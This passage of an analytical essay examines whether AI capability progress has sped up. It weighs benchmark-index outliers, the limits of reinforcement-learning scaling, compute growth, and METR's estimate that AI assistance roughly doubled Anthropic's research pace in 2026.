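A separate calculation using Epoch AI's formulas shows how much the cut-off can matter. It assumes a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, where mid-range scores typically miss their expected value by 10 percentage points. The capability that best fits a perfect score is 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty if that score counts as 99.9%, and 17 points above if it counts as 99%. This 4-point difference is for one test, and the model's overall score also depends on its other tests.

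Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Every included model therefore has some informative scores, but a leading model may have barely more than four.

### Why the next scores may be closer to the line

Record scores tend to be a little too high, because a lucky error helps a model set a record. Suppose five companies released equally capable models, and each score had an independent error of about 2 points. The highest of the five would be 2.3 points too high on average. The next model would then tend to score lower even if it were equally capable, because its error is as likely to be negative as positive. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

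The same reasoning applies to the distance from the trend line. If measurement error causes half the variance around the line, about half of Fable 5.2's 6-point gap should be error, and a fair guess at its true position would be 3 points above the line.

The near-tie with GPT-6.2 Astra makes luck alone a less likely explanation, because two companies would have had to get large positive errors at the same time. But the two results are not independent. Both models will appear too far above the trend line if the line is too low, or if the revised index overstates the capability of models that score near the maximum on its tests.

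### Do other measures agree?

These models also rank at the top on other public measures, but none of those measures has been kept on a fixed scale for long enough to test whether the pace of progress has changed.

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. On 1 September it gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66, compared with 62 for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Soon afterwards, a comparison by the software company Improvado listed Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as tied at 53 on the same index. Fable 5.1's 13-point drop suggests that Artificial Analysis had rescaled the index. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led in November with 65. That is 12 points above Fable 5.1 if the score is on the same scale as the 53, but one point below it if the score is on the older scale.

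Part of the high score may come from using more computing power on each answer. O'Shei notes that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced nearly four times as much text as the typical competing model.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. They rated Astra poor at software engineering and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. The top two models swap places depending on the test, as we would expect if they are nearly tied. GDPx came out in November, so there is no earlier trend to compare these scores with.

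The mix of tests also affects the ECI. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics benchmarks but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. An index with more mathematics would have risen more in September.

Hong tested six models, including the two that lead the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. This pass-or-fail result doesn't show whether progress has sped up. METR's time horizons were still doubling in November at about the same pace as in 2025, so they show no sign of a further speed-up.

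### What each path implies for May 2027

The line rises by about 14.2 points a year, or 7.0 points (14.2 × 181/365) over the 181 days from 9 November 2026 to 9 May 2027. Each of the three explanations of Fable 5.2's score implies a different score for a leading model released on the later date, but these scores are not forecasts.

| Explanation | Starting level | Gain by 9 May | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|
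| Outlier | 167.9 (the line) | 7.0 | 175 |
| Jump | 174 | 7.0 | 181 |
| Doubled rate | 174 | 14.1 | 188 |

The doubled rate could have started before November. If it had started with Fable 5 in June, the record would have risen from 162.5 to 174 by 9 November, as it did, and would reach 188 by May. But a doubled rate would also have put the frontier at about 166 by the end of July, and several strong models released that month did not match Fable 5. A speed-up that began in June but has already ended would lead to 181, the same score as a one-time jump.

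If the score was an outlier, the old line won't reach 174 until about mid-April 2027. Strong models released over the winter should then mostly score between 168 and 174, and the record should barely move. A clear new record in January or February would count against this explanation.

The number of new releases needed to tell an outlier from a jump depends on the error in each score. The 90% intervals for leading models in the September data are typically about 6 points wide, which implies a standard error of nearly 2 points. The outlier and jump predictions are 6 points apart at any date. With a 2-point error and a 5% chance of a wrong verdict either way, two new leading models are enough. If the revised index accounts for 3 of those 6 points, it takes five. The analyst has to count every flagship model, because looking only at record-setters would hide the evidence for an outlier.

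Distinguishing a one-time jump from a doubled rate takes longer because both predictions start at the same uncertain level. The next table gives the number of new models needed around each date to tell them apart at the same error rate.

| Date | Distance between the predictions | Models needed, starting from Fable 5.2 alone | Models needed, starting from Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
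| February 2027 | 3.6 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| May 2027 | 7.0 | about 8 | 2 |
| August 2027 | 10.6 | 1 | 1 |

In February, even perfectly measured new scores would leave too much doubt about where the frontier stood in November. By May, two models are enough if the November tie was real. These figures assume independent errors, but models that take the same tests tend to share errors, which cancel when the analyst compares two scores. The 13 records up to June scattered around their line by only about 1.2 points, so the comparison may need fewer models than the table suggests.

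All the readings also have to come from one version of the index. Epoch AI will have refitted the index many times by May, and a shift of 3 points, as large as Astra's, would be almost half the gap between a jump and a doubled rate. The solution is to refit the September line to the May version's scores for models released up to 1 September 2026, then compare later models with that line.

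## Do the causes of the speed-up show whether it will last?

The causes only partly show whether the speed-up will last. Some of it came from sources that run out, mainly reinforcement learning, which developers could expand very quickly because they had started with so little of it. Several analysts therefore expected progress to slow in 2026, but it hasn't slowed yet. AI that helps with AI research may now be sustaining the speed-up instead, at least at Anthropic. That source could keep going, since better AI can help more with research, but Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence for it.

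### Growing from a small base

Suppose a company spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning. If the budget is fixed, this spending can grow a hundredfold before it uses the whole budget. In practice the budget grows too. The assumed growth rates in the table are fourfold every year for the budget, the rate Epoch AI gives for training runs, and tenfold every four months for reinforcement learning spending, as happened at OpenAI between o1 and o3.

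| Time | Whole budget | Reinforcement learning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 4 months | 159 | 10 | 6% |
| 8 months | 252 | 100 | 40% |
| 10 months | 317 | 316 | about 100% |

From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget, so its growth falls from a thousandfold a year to fourfold. On the mathematics and coding tests for which developers have published curves, scores rise by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase took four months before the limit and takes about twenty months after it. The earlier gains remain, but the speed-up is temporary. A real company would slow down sooner, because it also needs computing power for other things.

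In 2025 Epoch AI tried to estimate how much further companies could scale up reasoning training. Companies publish little about this, so it had to rely on a few models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to teach its R1 model to reason, at a cost of around $1 million. That was about 20% of the cost of training the underlying model, so spending on reasoning training could grow fivefold before it matched that cost. The largest training runs used 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times as many as R1's reasoning training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were hurrying to spend hundreds of millions.

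Epoch AI concluded that if the best reasoning models were near R1's scale and kept growing tenfold every three to five months, they would catch up with the largest training runs by 2026, and progress might then slow. Progress could stall earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems to train on or had to use most of their computing power for experiments. It could also continue regardless if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains.

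### The price of more reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord used two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, to estimate how much computing power further gains would take. Letting the model use a hundred times as much computing power per answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take about ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning.

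Reinforcement learning was good value while it made up a tiny part of the total training cost. The table below sets the cost of pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, at 1. Ord gives 5.5 for the last step, and the other rows use the same addition.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training cost | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
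| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 |

In July 2025 the AI company xAI presented a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. One more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might bring another jump in reasoning ability, but it would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Computing power per answer has a different limit, its recurring cost. According to Ord, most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from using much longer reasoning well, about 30 times as long in one example. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that data on reinforcement learning are limited. If the cost keeps falling,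 developers can afford a little more computation per answer each year, so this source of gains may shrink without disappearing. Fable 5.2's long, expensive answers show that it was still in use in November 2026.

### The slowdown that hasn't come

The most specific forecast is in the LessWrong post from early 2026 that predicts slower growth in time horizons once reinforcement learning runs out of room. The post gives their growth as about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold before. Its chart shows the old seven-month doubling time returning by the end of 2026, but its text puts the full return in 2027. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then returned to the old rate, they would stay about ten times as long as the old trend implies, a lead of two years.

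| Forecast | What it implied | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Reinforcement learning reaches its limit by 2026, and progress may slow | The record ECI score rose almost twice as fast from October 2025 to June 2026 as in the ten months before |
| Ord, October 2025 | Cheap gains end after one more tenfold increase, or within months at the pace from o1 to o3 | No slowdown on the ECI or in time horizons by November 2026 |
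| LessWrong post, early 2026 | Growth of time horizons slows during 2026 | METR's doubling time was about 3.6 months in November, the same as in 2025 |

None of these forecasts has come true so far, though the full return to the old pace that the LessWrong post predicted could still happen by 2027. The reasoning behind them may still be right about reinforcement learning, since Epoch AI and Ord estimated how far that one method could grow, and capability depends on other things too. Developers don't publish how much reinforcement learning they do, so outsiders can't tell whether it still has room to grow or whether something else has replaced it.

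The LessWrong post also forecast that AI would double the pace of companies' research only around early 2028, and only if the fast trend continued until models could handle tasks of about six months. METR now thinks that Anthropic's research pace had roughly doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI, though the task lengths METR measured were still about a week.

### Faster growth in computing power

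A company can also speed up progress by expanding its whole computing budget faster. If the budget grew sixfold a year instead of fourfold, the part of progress that comes from computing power would speed up by 29% (log 6 / log 4 = 1.29). The speed-up would last as long as the budget kept growing sixfold a year, which depends on whether the company can pay for it.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Each company's own growth rate had hardly changed, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth rose mainly because Anthropic had become a larger part of the total.

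In an invented example, one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their total rises from 11 to 45, 222 and then 1,429, so its yearly growth increases from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.4-fold, although neither company has sped up. The total settles at tenfold growth only if the second company keeps up its pace after it becomes the larger one. The LessWrong post predicts that the expansion of computing power will slow after about 2030 in any case, because by then it would cost trillions of dollars.

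### How much does AI help AI researchers?

AI that speeds up research is the most obvious cause that could sustain itself, since each better model could help build the next. Its effect is hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to measure it in experiments with software developers, but more and more refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably gained less from AI than those who left, so the measured speed-up is probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the study put the speed-up at 1.04 to 1.2 times.

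Anthropic instead surveyed its staff, who reported a fourfold gain in productivity in April 2026. That figure is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated the gain at 1.7 times for research work as a whole. Staff self-reports are a weak guide. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and objected to its small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately.

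Anthropic itself calculated that even a true fourfold gain in staff output would less than double the pace of progress. Cotra explains that capability grows through extra computing power as well as better methods. If better methods account for half of progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate requires nine times as much work. By the same arithmetic, a fourfold gain in work doubles the rate at which methods improve and makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

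Cotra's argument also suggests that such a speed-up will last only if each new model adds enough to the help AI gives researchers. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more every month to hold the faster pace. Cotra estimates that Anthropic needs perhaps a tenfold gain from AI by now, and its staff informally report about twelvefold. If AI's help stopped growing, progress would gradually return towards its old rate, as it does after a one-time doubling of research effort.

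Anthropic has also published measures of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. In one of them, its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, so the gain is smaller if agents write longer code for the same job. Kwa calls this a personal opinion and says that colleagues at METR disagree.

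OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. The report warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with such figures. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

In a second report on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and only for tasks whose outcome it could check. More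 than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data to question forecasts based on METR's measurements. Extrapolating from benchmark scores suggests September's best models could do tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes for real work inside the company. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Some of the requests in OpenAI's data may have been impossible for anyone. That would lower OpenAI's figure, but it would explain the slow growth only if the share of impossible requests was rising.

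These measures describe researchers' work, not the resulting pace of progress. A company can write eight times as much code and still have to wait for the same number of experiments to finish.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct estimate of the pace itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

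Scores on Anthropic's index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

The jump at Mythos Preview could explain a good part of the 1.9 ratio. The model came out about halfway through the year that METR measured, and it was 5.8 points above the old trend line, which rose 13.6 points a year. A jump of size J in the middle of a year makes a straight line fitted to that year steeper by 1.5 × J points a year. Here that adds 8.7 points a year, which would give a ratio of 1.6 (22.3 / 13.6) even if the underlying pace had not changed.

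Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that its unreleased models don't. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A single jump would produce a lower figure than 1.9, but the gap is too small to rule out that explanation using the index alone.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.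 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That is close to 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9, where 80% is METR's guess at AI's share. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They then reran their model of AI progress and kept only the runs that matched the new figure. In half of those runs, AI able to replace a company's entire human research team arrives by February 2027. The date is later if AI made progress only 1.2 times as fast in May. The result depends on METR's 80% guess, and the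 grounds for it aren't public.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that the guess is too high. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives a 44% share for AI's help, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

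The rest would come from computing power, and how long that gain lasts depends on where Anthropic gets the computing power. If the company moves it to research from other uses, such as serving customers, the gain ends when there is no more to move, just as it does for reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of the budget. If the whole budget grows faster, the gain can last for years.

### The speed-up that came before the help

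AI can't have caused the first speed-up, whether that began in April 2024, as Epoch AI first estimated, or with o1-preview in September. The first coding agents that might have helped researchers much, built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, appeared in autumn 2025. Critics argue that if reinforcement learning caused the 2024 speed-up, it may also explain what has happened since, and the pace will fall once the gains from it run out.

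nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, applied this argument to Anthropic in November 2026. On the public ECI, the slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's didn't. Anthropic's slope doubled in late 2025. The frontier as a whole never sped up twice, because OpenAI held the top scores after its own speed-up and Anthropic caught up after its later one. Anthropic's break might then be the reasoning speed-up arriving a year late, and it would need no help from AI researchers. METR's ratio for all developers, 1.4 against 1.9 for Anthropic alone, is what this account predicts, although METR offers other explanations, such as understated scores for Anthropic's earlier models.

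One source of faster progress may take over as another fades. In an invented example, progress would run at 8 points a year without any new source. Reinforcement learning adds 6 points a year at first and then less and less, while the contribution from AI's help with research grows from zero.

| Half-year | Old rate | Reinforcement learning | AI research | Total (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
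| 1st | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 2nd | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 3rd | 8 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 4th | 8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 5th | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

For two years the record rises steadily by 14 points a year, about the pace Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, while its cause changes completely. A test for a break in the trend would not detect this change. METR describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025 and AI accounts for most of it now. But a hidden change of cause could explain almost any steady slope, so this explanation needs separate evidence that AI's help grew at the right time. METR says it saw evidence of AI's effect inside Anthropic but could not publish it.

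OpenAI's record is evidence against the pace falling soon. If reinforcement learning doubled OpenAI's slope in 2024, that slope has held for two years, well beyond the point at which Epoch AI and Ord expected the easy gains to end. Either reinforcement learning could yield more than they thought, in which case Anthropic, which started later, could keep gaining from it well into 2027, or something replaced it at OpenAI as well. OpenAI's agents can't have been much of that replacement before 2026, since in March they still failed at three-quarters of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them.
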